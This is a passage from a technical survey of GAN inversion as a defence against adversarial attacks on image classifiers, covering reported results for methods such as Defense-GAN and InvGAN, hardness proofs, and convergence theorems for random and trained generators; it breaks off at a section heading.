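In the proof, the data's superlevel set has at least n_X pieces, the codes' superlevel set has at most n_Z, and G cannot increase the number of pieces. But the proof also requires G to map the codes' superlevel set exactly onto that of the generated points. This is not true in general, because G lowers the density wherever it stretches space.

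A one-dimensional example shows that the second theorem fails as stated. Suppose the data consists of two equally common classes, at −3 and 3, with a little Gaussian noise. Let G map each quantile of a standard Gaussian to the same quantile of the data. G is continuous and reproduces the data distribution exactly, so the superlevel sets agree even though n_Z = 1 and n_X = 2.

The simpler argument about the range still holds, because the generator in the example can produce points in the gap between −3 and 3, although it rarely does. Inversion searches for the closest point, regardless of how rarely the generator produces it. Penalising unlikely codes would not necessarily help, because the most likely code, z = 0, produces the point halfway between the classes.

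The argument does not establish how close the in-between images are to clean ones. If they are all far from clean images relative to the attack budget, they do little harm.

Jang and colleagues experimented on points in a plane, arranged in two or three curves with one class per curve. They compared class-ignorant generators, which had one Gaussian fewer than there were classes, with class-aware generators, which learned each class from its own Gaussian. They moved points off their curves by 0.2, inverted them, and measured how far the results were from the original points.

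| Dataset | Average error, class-ignorant | Average error, class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-aware generators reduced the error by 71% to 77%. With the class-ignorant ones, the average error was several times the original displacement of 0.2, so inversion did more harm than the perturbation.

Some of these failures occurred because the range is connected, which let a search end between two curves. In others, the search started on the wrong curve and got stuck there. The class-aware method also starts a search on each curve, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the range. When Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starting points, the class-aware method still produced decision boundaries that looked closer to the ideal, but they judged this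 only from plots.

The experiments also used reversible generators, whose codes have as many numbers as their outputs. They used no images. *MAD-VAE* (2020) adopted some of the methods for an image defence based on a variational autoencoder.

### Classifying by the best-fitting class

A conditional generator G(z, c) takes a class label c as well as a code, so each class has its own range. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, use such a generator to replace the classifier altogether. For every class c, they search for the code that minimises

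‖G(z, c) − x'‖ − β log P(z),

where log P(z) is the average log-density of the code's numbers under the Gaussian used in training, and β = 0.5. The predicted label is the class with the lowest loss. Each class gets ten searches of 200 steps.

Without the penalty on unlikely codes, clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 86.7% on MNIST and from 84.5% to 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST. This may be because unusual codes let the generator imitate one class while using another class's label. If so, this is another case where the generator's range is too large.

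This method has a useful property that Defense-GAN lacks. For any fixed code, changing the image by δ changes the loss by at most ‖δ‖, so the lowest loss for each class also changes by at most ‖δ‖. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise the correct class's lowest loss by at most ε and reduce a rival's by at most ε. If every search comes within τ of the lowest loss, the label stays correct whenever

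lowest rival loss − lowest correct-class loss > 2ε + τ

on the clean image. A proof that the search converges would therefore directly help to prove robustness, provided that this margin is large enough. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, perturbations can have an ℓ2 length of 8.4, so the margin would have to exceed 16.8 even with a perfect search.

Attackers can also compute the method's gradient without differentiating through the search. Once the search has found the best code z* for a class c, the gradient of that class's loss with respect to x' is the unit vector pointing from G(z*, c) to x'. Alirezaei and Tasdizen make a similar argument to show that their method does not hide its gradients.

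The tests included black-box attacks and white-box attacks that follow the inversion method's own losses, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Ranges cover results for two substitute classifiers. The adversarially trained classifiers in the table come from earlier papers.

| Attack | MNIST, inversion | MNIST, adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST, inversion | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
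| Black-box FGSM | 95.6–96.1% | 96.5–96.7% | 72.1–77.6% | 69.5–73.9% |
| White-box FGSM | 86.4% | 94.9% | 41.8% | 73.9% |
| White-box PGD | 85.8% | 92.0% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

Inversion did about as well as adversarial training against the black-box attack, but much worse against the white-box ones, especially on Fashion-MNIST. Its true robustness may be lower than measured, because PGD reduced MNIST accuracy by less than a percentage point more than FGSM did, even though PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes one. The random starting codes may make the gradients noisy, in which case averaging the gradients over several runs could strengthen the attack.

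The number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the number of classes. With ten classes, one image takes 10 × 10 × 200 = 20,000 steps, ten times as many as Defense-GAN with the same L and R. With 1,000 classes, it would take two million. Alirezaei and Tasdizen tested only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### Starting the search from an encoder

An encoder network can estimate a code in a single pass. Xia and colleagues report that encoders often lose details, such as a person's identity, while gradient searches reconstruct images better but take much longer. Hybrid methods start the search from the encoder's estimate.

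*Invert and Defend*, whose authors include Samangouei and Chellappa of Defense-GAN, applies the hybrid approach to purification under the name InvGAN. The encoder learns entirely from generated images, so training needs no real data. Each training example starts with a random code z, from which the generator makes an image. The encoder I then estimates the code from that image. Its loss has three parts:

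- The distance between z and the estimate I(G(z)).
- The distance between G(z) and its reconstruction, with no reward for reducing it below a set value. The authors found that minimising this distance alone made reconstructions blurry.
- A penalty from a discriminator that tries to tell the reconstructions from the generator's original images.

The paper includes a theorem that an encoder which inverts its training examples accurately will probably also invert new generated images. The theorem assumes that similar codes lead to similar estimates and that every new code is close to a training code. Two random codes of 100 Gaussian numbers are typically about √200 ≈ 14 apart, so the number of training codes required grows exponentially with the length of the code. The theorem does not cover attacked images.

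The encoder's effect on clean images was large. These results are for CIFAR-10 with a fairly simple generator.

| Inversion method | Mean squared error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a random code, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| Encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 59% |

Gradient descent from a random code came closest to the input in squared error, but the classifier labelled its reconstructions correctly least often. A small squared error is therefore a poor guide to whether a reconstruction preserves the class, even without an attack. This is a problem for Defense-GAN, which picks the restart with the lowest squared error.

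For the defence tests, InvGAN used one search of 1,000 steps. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacked only the classifier. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on the first two datasets and 8/255 on the others. Two more attacks targeted the whole system. One replaced the search with the encoder, so the attacker could follow the gradient of the classifier applied to G(I(x')). The other was BPDA, which runs the real defence but computes gradients with a simpler function. Each cell lists Defense-GAN's accuracy first and InvGAN's second.

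| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Encoder-based | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% / 99% | 83% / 78% | 96% / 99% | 92% / 92% | 79% / 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81% / 88% | 34% / 28% | 80% / 87% | 54% / 49% | 59% / 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44% / 66% | 43% / 60% | 44% / 58% | 44% / 61% | no result |
| CelebA | 89% / 93% | 88% / 90% | 88% / 92% | 89% / 90% | no result |

InvGAN consistently did better than Defense-GAN on clean images, but slightly worse under FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It may do worse there because a better starting code helps the search reproduce large perturbations as well as clean images, or because the perturbations mislead the encoder. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

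The attacks on the whole system were evidently weak. On Fashion-MNIST, InvGAN's accuracy was 71% under BPDA but only 28% under FGSM, which is computed without the defence. Since an attacker can choose FGSM, 28% is an upper limit on robust accuracy at that budget. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the authors left out BPDA because it produced very large, visible perturbations. They inferred from this that small perturbations rarely defeat InvGAN, but only an attack held to a fixed budget could test that.

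InvGAN also detects attacks differently, by comparing the features that the classifier computes for the image before and after inversion rather than comparing pixels. The usual measure of a detector is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On CIFAR-10, InvGAN's AUC was 0.81 for FGSM, versus 0.65 for Defense-GAN. For the encoder-based attack it was only 0.55, and on CelebA it was 0.48. This fits the earlier prediction that the residual reveals little about perturbations aimed at the generator's range.

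Small perturbations can also disrupt inversion. *UnGANable* (2022) uses them to protect photographs of faces from unwanted editing, with one version for searches that start from random codes and another for searches that start with an encoder. An attacker could similarly make a purifier's search return an image of the wrong class.

### Learning an easier search

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion*, leave the generator unchanged and make its codes easier to search. They introduce a new variable u and train a mapping network m that turns it into a code, so that the search minimises

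‖G(m(u)) − x'‖²

over u instead of z, or a similar loss. During training, they run searches and record the values of u along the way. They then adjust m to lower the loss at all the recorded points, and repeat the process with new searches. Because early points count as well as late ones, the mapping network learns to make the loss fall quickly.

Liu and colleagues report faster and more accurate StyleGAN inversion. Like other improvements to the search, this can reduce the optimisation shortfall τ but not the representation gap γ. A faster search may also start to reproduce the perturbation sooner, so a defender would have to retune the number of steps.

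The accuracy in their adversarial defence experiment is not evidence about GAN inversion, with or without a learned landscape, because the defence did not invert a generator. It changed the input to reduce a self-supervised loss, which needs no class labels. In the June 2022 preprint, they tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers that were already robust, under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 256/255, or about 1.0. The preprint does not describe an adaptive attack.

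### Beyond small images

GAN inversion can now handle high-resolution images. The survey by Xia and colleagues lists many methods that work at 1024 × 1024 pixels, mostly on faces. But a general image classifier needs a generator that covers many kinds of object, and the methods listed for such generators work at lower resolutions. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs of thousands of kinds of object, the survey lists one method at 128 × 128 pixels and another at 256 × 256. According to Poirier-Ginter and Lalonde, the 256 × 256 method adjusts the generator's weights for each image. This lets the search reach more images, so it may also make perturbations easier to copy.

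Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, built a defence for face images at 1024 × 1024 pixels. They argue that computation limits methods such as Defense-GAN at high resolution. Their system uses an encoder to find a StyleGAN2 code for the input, then changes the code slightly to generate copies with altered features, such as a different smile. If the classifier labels the copies inconsistently, the system flags the input as an attack. It detected 90% to 100% of the adversarial images in their tests, which included attackers who knew the detector. These results do not show that a classifier would label attacked faces correctly after inversion, because the system is designed to detect attacks.

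Most of the evidence on using GAN inversion to purify images before classification still comes from small images. *Invert and Defend* used CelebA photographs, which are larger than MNIST digits, but only for a narrow classification task. In 2023, Thaker and colleagues used a newer generator, StyleGAN-XL, but on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels.

No purifier from 2025 or 2026 seems to invert a GAN to protect a classifier. Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), for example, presents a diffusion-based purifier that removes the protective perturbations added to photographs to guard against AI editing. It also tests the purifier on images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on classifiers.

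*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) still uses StyleGAN2 inversion, at 256 × 256 pixels, but as the editing method that the protective perturbations are meant to block. To remove those perturbations, it uses an image-to-image model with instructions such as "Denoise the image".

Diffusion models can also be inverted. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) runs a diffusion model's steps backwards to find the noise that would produce a given image, then forwards to reconstruct the image. In its example, the ℓ2 distance between input and reconstruction was 0.004 for clean images and between 0.034 and 0.669 for three kinds of attacked image. The method adjusts the image's internal representation until a loss based on this reconstruction falls below a threshold. The attacks target the image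 generator Stable Diffusion, so these distances do not show whether the method would protect a classifier.

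## When gradient descent provably finds the latent code: generators with random weights

Defense-GAN needed several restarts to reconstruct images well, while Lipton and Tripathi recovered every code in their best experiment with a single search. Several theorems give conditions under which one search is enough. None covers every generator, because inversion is hard in the worst case. Most of the theorems assume that the generator's weights are random.

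### Why inversion is hard in general

The theorems mainly concern generators of the form

G(z) = relu(W_d ⋯ relu(W₂ relu(W₁z))),

where d is the number of layers, each W is a matrix of weights, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of a weight matrix belongs to one neuron. The neuron is active if its weighted sum of inputs is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. The latent code has k numbers and the image has n.

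A single layer is easy to invert if the generator can produce the image exactly. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) point out that every positive pixel then gives a linear equation for the code and every zero pixel gives a linear inequality, a system that linear programming solves quickly. With more layers, the defender doesn't know which hidden neurons were active. Knowing this would reduce the generator to a linear map, but there are too many possible activation patterns to try them all, and the codes that produce a given image can form a non-convex set.

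Lei and colleagues prove that this difficulty is fundamental. For a two-layer network whose codes contain only 1s and −1s, it is NP-complete to decide whether any code produces a given output. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network, so finding a code would solve the puzzle. A second theorem extends the result to four-layer networks with real-valued codes.

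*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows how a network can force real numbers to behave like 1s and −1s. The network clips each of the k numbers to the interval from −1 to 1 and adds up their absolute values, so the total can equal k only if every clipped number is −1 or 1. The paper concludes that exact inversion takes time exponential in the length of the code, assuming a standard conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

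These proofs use networks constructed to be hard to invert, so they don't show that trained generators are also hard to invert. A defence also needs only a good reconstruction, which may be easier to find than an exact one.

### Working backwards through random layers

Lei and colleagues also give a fast method for random generators with independent Gaussian weights and layers each at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. About half the neurons in a layer are then active, which gives more equations than unknowns in the previous layer. The method solves these equations layer by layer, from the image back to the code. For images the generator can produce, it finds the exact code with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as k grows.

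Noise makes it harder to tell which neurons were active. Lei and colleagues can still bound the error if each layer is at least five times as wide as the previous one and the noise is small enough. When no pixel changes by more than t, no number in the recovered code is wrong by more than (2/c)^d · t, where d is the network's depth and c is a constant no greater than 2. The bound holds for any perturbation of that size, including one chosen by an attacker, but it can grow exponentially with depth.

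Recovering the code requires some expansion. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that if a layer has k inputs and fewer than 2k neurons, at least two different inputs give the same output. Some input leaves k neurons inactive, so at most k − 1 equations remain for k unknowns. This non-uniqueness matters less for a defence, which can use any code that produces the right image.

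### The loss surface of a random generator

Inversion-based defences normally search for the latent code by gradient descent through the whole generator. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, gave the first analysis of where such a search could get stuck. They study the loss ½‖G(z) − G(z*)‖², assuming that the input is exactly G(z*) for some true code z*, with no noise. They also assume that the weights are Gaussian and that each layer is wider than the previous one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the previous width.

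The proof uses the random weights only to establish the weight distribution condition. A weight matrix with rows w_i satisfies this condition with constant κ if, for all non-zero inputs u and v,

‖ Σ_i 1[w_i·u > 0] 1[w_i·v > 0] w_i w_iᵀ − Q(u,v) ‖ ≤ κ,

where Q(u,v) = (π − θ)/(2π) · I + (sin θ)/(2π) · M.

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only the neurons that are active for both inputs. θ is the angle between u and v, and I is the identity matrix. M swaps the directions of u and v and maps every vector perpendicular to both of them to zero. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

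Q is the average value of the sum when the weights are Gaussian. The condition requires the layer's sum to stay close to this average for every pair of inputs at once. For example, Q is I/2 when the inputs are identical, because about half the neurons are active, and zero when the inputs are opposite, because no neuron is active for both.

If κ is small, the angle between two inputs almost completely determines the angle between their outputs. An angle θ becomes approximately

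g(θ) = arccos( [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / π ).

Opposite inputs, which are 180° apart, give outputs 90° apart. The next layer reduces this to 71°.

Hand and Voroninski apply this result to all layers and find that the gradient of the loss is close to

2^(−d) · [ z − αz* − β(‖z*‖/‖z‖)z ],

where α and β depend only on the depth and on the angle between z and z*. There are three cases:

- If z points in the same direction as z*, then α = 1 and β = 0, so the expression is zero only at z = z*.
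- If z points in the opposite direction, then α = 0, and the expression is zero only at z = −βz*.
- At any other angle, α is positive and z* is not parallel to z, so the terms cannot cancel.

A search may stall at the code −βz*, which is a false solution. The actual gradient only approximates the expression, so the theorem has to exclude a small region around each of z* and −βz*. Everywhere else, the negative gradient points downhill, except at z = 0, which is a local maximum where every direction leads down.

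Repeatedly applying g to 180° shows how the false solution changes with depth. The last column compares the squared error at the false solution with the error of an all-zero image.

| Layers d | Angle between images from opposite codes | False solution | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71° | −0.32z* | 90% |
| 3 | 60° | −0.49z* | 76% |
| 5 | 47° | −0.68z* | 54% |
| 10 | 31° | −0.85z* | 27% |

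In a deep random generator, opposite codes produce similar images, so the false solution fits the input fairly well and is harder to distinguish from the true code.

### An algorithm that avoids the false solution

Hand and Voroninski did not prove that any particular algorithm converges. Huang, Hand and colleagues (2018), in *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors*, did so for gradient descent with one extra check:

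1. Start from any non-zero code z.
2. Compute the loss at z and at −z, and continue from whichever is lower.
3. Take a gradient step and return to step 2.

The check works because the false solution lies almost opposite the true code and has a higher loss. If the search gets close to the false solution, flipping the sign of the current code moves it near z*. In a trained generator with biases, false solutions may not lie opposite the true code, so random restarts are a more general remedy.

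Huang and colleagues prove that the search converges in two phases. It first reaches a region around z*. The error then shrinks by a fixed factor at every step until only error caused by noise remains. Without noise, the search converges to z* itself.

The proof uses each assumption for a different purpose:

- Because the network has only ReLUs and no biases, it is linear within each of a finite number of regions. The proof therefore has to control only finitely many matrices.
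- Gaussian weights make it possible to calculate the average gradient and find all the points where it vanishes.
- Wide layers keep the actual gradient close to that average for every code at once, because each layer averages over many neurons.
- The noise e has to be small because it can shift the gradient by up to 2‖e‖/2^(d/2), which could otherwise create new places to get stuck.

The sign check is also the reason for the theorem's most extreme requirement, κ ≤ K/d⁹⁰, where K is an unspecified constant. If we ignore constants and noise and measure distances relative to ‖z*‖, the region around the true code has radius r = d⁹√κ, and the region around the false solution has radius d⁸√r. The proof that the sign check picks the right region works only if both radii are at most d⁻¹⁰. Keeping the second radius that small requires r ≤ d⁻³⁶, and therefore κ ≤ d⁻⁹⁰.

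Heckel and colleagues prove a related theorem for random noise and say they did not try to find the best powers of d, the number of layers. Their bound on the length of the first phase is proportional to d⁸⁶, which is about 8 × 10²⁵ for two layers. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues with a two-layer random generator, steady convergence began after about 20 steps. That generator had 10 latent numbers, 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, and the algorithm was given only 150 random measurements of the output. Heckel and colleagues also found that their searches usually succeeded without the sign check.

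### Later theorems with weaker assumptions

Daskalakis and colleagues remove the logarithm from the width requirement, proving that Gaussian weights satisfy the weight distribution condition if each layer is wider than the previous one by a factor that depends on κ but not on the width. Earlier proofs divided the possible inputs into very small balls, because a small change in the input can switch neurons on or off and change the sum abruptly. Their proof uses larger regions whose shapes depend on the weights, so there are fewer cases to cover. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, the logarithm is about 7, so the practical gain is small compared with the factor that depends on κ.

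*PLUGIn* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a different algorithm and requires layer i to have at least about 5^i · k neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the length of the latent code. A layer can therefore be narrower than the one before it if both are wide enough. With k = 20, for example, the third layer needs about 2,500 neurons, even if the second has 5,000.

*Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) removes this exponential growth, requiring only a width proportional to k and a power of the depth. The proof needs the weight distribution condition to hold only for inputs that a layer can receive from the earlier layers, a much smaller set than all possible vectors. The theorem still requires κ < K/d⁹⁰.

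*Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) adds random noise to the gradient steps and proves convergence to the true image under what it calls mild assumptions on the generator. This noise is part of the search and is unrelated to noise in the input. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a deep linear network to recover signals from incomplete measurements, whereas a defence searches the codes of a generator that is already trained.

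Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, ask when the code is unique, regardless of how one searches for it. Their conditions can be checked for trained weights as well as random ones. For almost all weight matrices, the conditions amount to the following:

- The first hidden layer has at least k active neurons.
- The number of active neurons roughly doubles or more from each hidden layer to the next.
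- The last hidden layer has no more active neurons than half the number of pixels.

These limits are strict for small images. With 784 pixels, the last hidden layer can have at most 392 active neurons, the one before it 196, and the one before that 98. A generator with 100 latent numbers can therefore have at most two hidden layers. A generator that breaks these conditions may still be useful for a defence, because the defence does not need a unique code.

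Aberdam and colleagues also give a layer-by-layer algorithm with a recovery guarantee, but its conditions are much stricter. The number of active neurons can be at most 1/(3μ), where μ is the largest cosine between two columns of the relevant weights. If the next layer has 200 active neurons and random weights, typical cosines are about 1/√200 = 0.07, so the guarantee allows fewer than five active neurons. A related algorithm without this guarantee reconstructed images better than gradient descent in their tests on trained GANs.

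### Random noise and chosen perturbations

The theorems treat noise in the input very differently. In the table, e is the noise, and "any" means the bound also holds for a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

| Result | Noise covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bora and colleagues | Any | Image error bounded by the noise, the representation gap and the optimisation shortfall |
| Hand and Voroninski | None | Downhill directions outside small regions |
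| Lei and colleagues | Any, if small | Code error proportional to the noise, with a factor that can grow exponentially with depth |
| Huang and colleagues | Any, if very small | Image error at most a constant times ‖e‖ |
| Heckel and colleagues | Gaussian | Squared image error about k/n of the squared noise, up to factors for depth and width |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Any, if small | Code error at most a constant times 2^d · ‖e‖ |
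| Joshi and colleagues | Unrelated to the weights | Error at most about √(4^d · k/n) · ‖e‖ |
| Cocola | Any, if very small | Image error at most a constant times ‖e‖ |
| Aberdam and colleagues | Any | Code error proportional to the noise, with a factor for each layer |

Bora and colleagues' result covers the broadest set of inputs, including clean images outside the generator's range, but it assumes that the search has already come close to the best possible reconstruction. The other results in the table, apart from Hand and Voroninski's, prove that a particular algorithm finds such a reconstruction under their assumptions.

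Inversion removes most random noise because a ReLU generator's range lies within a finite number of flat pieces, each with at most k dimensions. Projecting Gaussian noise onto one of these pieces keeps only about k/n of its squared length, as in the linear example. The noise could by chance line up better with one of the many other pieces, and accounting for this adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

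Heckel and colleagues tested the theory for random weights on MNIST, using trained decoders with 10 or 20 latent numbers. As predicted, the squared error grew in proportion to the noise variance, and about twice as fast with 20 latent numbers as with 10. The smaller decoder reproduced clean digits less accurately.

As with the linear generator, an attacker can prevent this averaging by turning a clean image G(z*) into another image G(z') that the generator can produce. An algorithm that inverts clean images perfectly will return G(z'), so its error will equal the length of δ. No algorithm can avoid this without getting some clean images wrong, because an unaltered image G(z') would be identical to the attacked one.

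For an arbitrary perturbation, no theorem can therefore guarantee an image error smaller than a constant times ‖δ‖. The bound of Joshi and colleagues can be smaller than ‖e‖, but only because it assumes the noise was not chosen by an attacker who knows the weights. In the example above, the input equals G(z'), so a convergence theorem can hold while the classifier may still give G(z') the wrong label.

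The bounds that cover chosen perturbations also apply only to small ones. Huang and colleagues require the noise's length to be at most about K/d⁴² times the image's, where K is another unspecified constant. With two layers (d = 2) and K = 1, this ratio is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. An MNIST image has a length of at most 28, so the noise could be no longer than about 6 × 10⁻¹², far below the ℓ2 attack budget of 2.0 in the earlier MNIST table.

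The same limit excludes unaltered photographs. Heckel and colleagues note that their theorem extends to images slightly outside the generator's range, with an added error proportional to the representation gap γ. If we treat this gap as noise in Huang and colleagues' theorem, even the gap of about 2.0 measured on MNIST is far too large.

### How far trained generators are from the assumptions

Hand and Voroninski cite evidence that the weights of trained networks often look Gaussian, and Heckel and colleagues name the image classifier AlexNet as an example. Looking Gaussian is not enough to satisfy the weight distribution condition, which also concerns how the neurons' weights relate to each other. If every neuron in a layer had the same Gaussian weights, a histogram of the weights would look Gaussian, but the layer's outputs would all be multiples of a single vector.

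The condition with κ = 1/d⁹⁰ also rules out every network of realistic size, random or trained. Suppose a small change in u switches off one neuron with weights w. The sum in the condition then jumps by wwᵀ, which has norm ‖w‖², while Q hardly changes. The sum must be within κ of Q both before and after the jump, so ‖w‖² is at most 2κ. In a layer with k inputs, the condition also requires the values of ‖w‖² for all the neurons to add up to about k, so the layer needs at least about k/(2κ) neurons. With two layers and κ = 1/2⁹⁰, this is about 6 × 10²⁶ neurons for each input.

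Thaker and colleagues also criticise the size of this constant, but they take d to be the number of latent dimensions and call 1/d⁹⁰ very small even for a generator with two. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, d is the number of layers, and the generator in that example has only one layer. The criticism is still correct for generators with two or more layers.

Even a less extreme κ requires an unusual structure, in which the columns of every weight matrix are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. This excludes the linear generator used earlier to explain early stopping, because its columns had different lengths. A generator has to learn such differences to reproduce real images.

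The main theorems also assume fully connected layers without biases, whereas GANs for images usually have convolutional layers and biases. According to Heckel and colleagues, later work extended the analysis of the loss surface to convolutional generators but did not prove that an algorithm converges.

Inversion also succeeds in experiments with small random networks and trained decoders, so these conditions are far from necessary. The theorems therefore do not explain why inversion often works on trained generators. Thaker and colleagues replace the assumptions about the weights with a local error bound, a condition on the gradient along the search path.

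## Convergence for trained generators: the local error bound

The convergence theorem of Thaker and colleagues replaces the assumption of random weights with the assumption that, during the search, the gradient never becomes very small compared with the remaining distance to the solution. A trained generator could satisfy this assumption, but it is harder to check than a property of the weights because it depends on the path the search takes.

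### What the theorem states

The input is an image that the generator can produce exactly, x = G(z*), and the loss is f(z) = ‖x − G(z)‖². Gradient descent with step size η moves from the code z_k to z_{k+1} = z_k − η∇f(z_k). There are two main assumptions:

- The generator's activation function is smooth, meaning twice differentiable with bounded derivatives. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, qualifies. The ReLU itself has a corner at zero, so it does not.
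- At every step of the search, ‖∇f(z_k)‖ ≥ μ‖z_k − z*‖ for some fixed μ > 0. This is the local error bound.

The theorem also uses two curvature bounds. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is ρ and the smallest is −ν, so ν measures how sharply the loss can curve downwards. Each step then satisfies

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ [1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2) + 4ην] · ‖z_k − z*‖².

If the factor in square brackets is below one, the search converges linearly. For this, η must be no larger than 1/(4ν) or 3/(2ρ), and it must lie strictly between the two values

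[3μ² ± √(9μ⁴ − 32μ²ρν)] / (4μ²ρ).

Such an interval exists only if μ² > 32ρν/9, so the gradient has to be strong enough to outweigh the negative curvature.

The gradient is −2Jᵀ(x − G(z)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. It vanishes when the remaining error x − G(z) is perpendicular to every direction in which a small change in the code can move the image. A search that reaches such a code stops there. The local error bound excludes these codes from the path, except for z* itself, along with long stretches where the loss is almost flat.

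The Hessian shows why the activation has to be smooth. It equals

2JᵀJ − 2 Σ_i (x_i − G_i(z)) ∇²G_i(z),

where i runs over the pixels. The first term is never negative, so all negative curvature comes from the second, which multiplies the remaining error by the second derivatives of the generator. At the corner of a ReLU the second derivative is infinite, and ν has no finite value. Rounding the corner gives a finite value, but possibly a large one. For example, the softplus function log(1 + e^(βt))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows, and its largest second derivative is β/4.

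### How the proof works

The proof starts by expanding the new squared error:

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² = ‖z_k − z*‖² − 2η⟨∇f(z_k), z_k − z*⟩ + η²‖∇f(z_k)‖².

The error shrinks if the middle term, an inner product, is large enough. On a convex loss this product is never negative, because the downhill direction always points at least partly towards the solution. Thaker and colleagues show that this remains almost true when the loss has some negative curvature:

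⟨∇f(z_k), z_k − z*⟩ ≥ 2η(1 − ηρ/2)‖∇f(z_k)‖² − ν‖z_{k+1} − z*‖².

The last term is the cost of the negative curvature. Substituting this into the expansion leaves

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − 4η²(3/4 − ηρ/2)‖∇f(z_k)‖² + 2ην‖z_{k+1} − z*‖².

The local error bound now replaces ‖∇f(z_k)‖² with μ²‖z_k − z*‖². The limit η ≤ 3/(2ρ) keeps the sign of this term from changing, and the limit η ≤ 1/(4ν) keeps the last term below 4ην‖z_k − z*‖².

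That final estimate is slightly loose. Solving the inequality for the new error instead gives the smaller factor [1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2)] / (1 − 2ην), which requires only μ² > 16ρν/9.

### Two numerical examples

If ρ = 1, ν = 0.01, μ = 0.5 and the step size is 1, the factor is 1 − 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.79. After 20 steps, the squared error is at most 0.9% of its initial value, so the distance to z* is less than a tenth of what it was at the start.

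The permitted step sizes run from about 0.055 to 1.44. The lower limit is unusual, since smaller steps are normally safer. It exists because the benefit of a small step in this formula is proportional to η², whereas the harm from negative curvature is proportional to η. At η = 0.05 the factor is 1.0002, which is above 1, so the bound does not guarantee convergence.

If μ is 0.1 instead, no step size qualifies. With these curvature bounds, μ would have to exceed 0.19, or 0.13 with the improved factor.

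The guaranteed rate can also be far slower than the actual rate. For the earlier linear generator with perpendicular columns of length 1 and 0.1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02, so ρ = 2, μ = 0.02 and ν = 0. With a step size of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the squared error falls to 1% of its initial value within about 46,000 steps, but the search takes at most about 230.

### Whether negative curvature has to be small

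The requirement that μ² exceed 32ρν/9 comes from the method of proof, and gradient descent can converge linearly without it. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, compare several conditions that guarantee linear convergence, including the error bound. Their argument follows the loss f instead of the distance to z*, and for inversion it has three steps:

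1. The gradient is zero at z* and the curvature is at most ρ, so f(z) ≤ (ρ/2)‖z − z*‖².
2. By the error bound, the right-hand side is at most ρ/(2μ²) · ‖∇f(z)‖².
3. A gradient step of size 1/ρ lowers f by at least ‖∇f(z)‖²/(2ρ), and therefore by at least a fraction μ²/ρ² of its current value.

Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ²/ρ², a bound that does not involve ν. (The paper's appendix gives a constant with μ where the derivation yields μ².) For ρ = 1 and μ = 0.1, values that Theorem 6 excludes, the factor is 0.99, and the loss falls to 1% of its initial value within 459 steps. The latent code also converges, although its distance from z* may temporarily increase.

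The function x² + 3 sin²(x), an example from Karimi and colleagues, illustrates the difference. It is not convex, but its only stationary point is the minimum at zero. Its second derivative ranges from −4 to 8, and the magnitude of its gradient is always at least 0.69 times the distance to zero. Theorem 6 would require this ratio to exceed 10.6, yet gradient descent with a step size of 1/8 converges linearly from any starting point.

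The loss is also the more useful quantity to follow for an inversion-based defence. It is the squared residual, so proving that it reaches its minimum shows that the optimisation shortfall τ goes to zero.

### Measurements on one-layer generators

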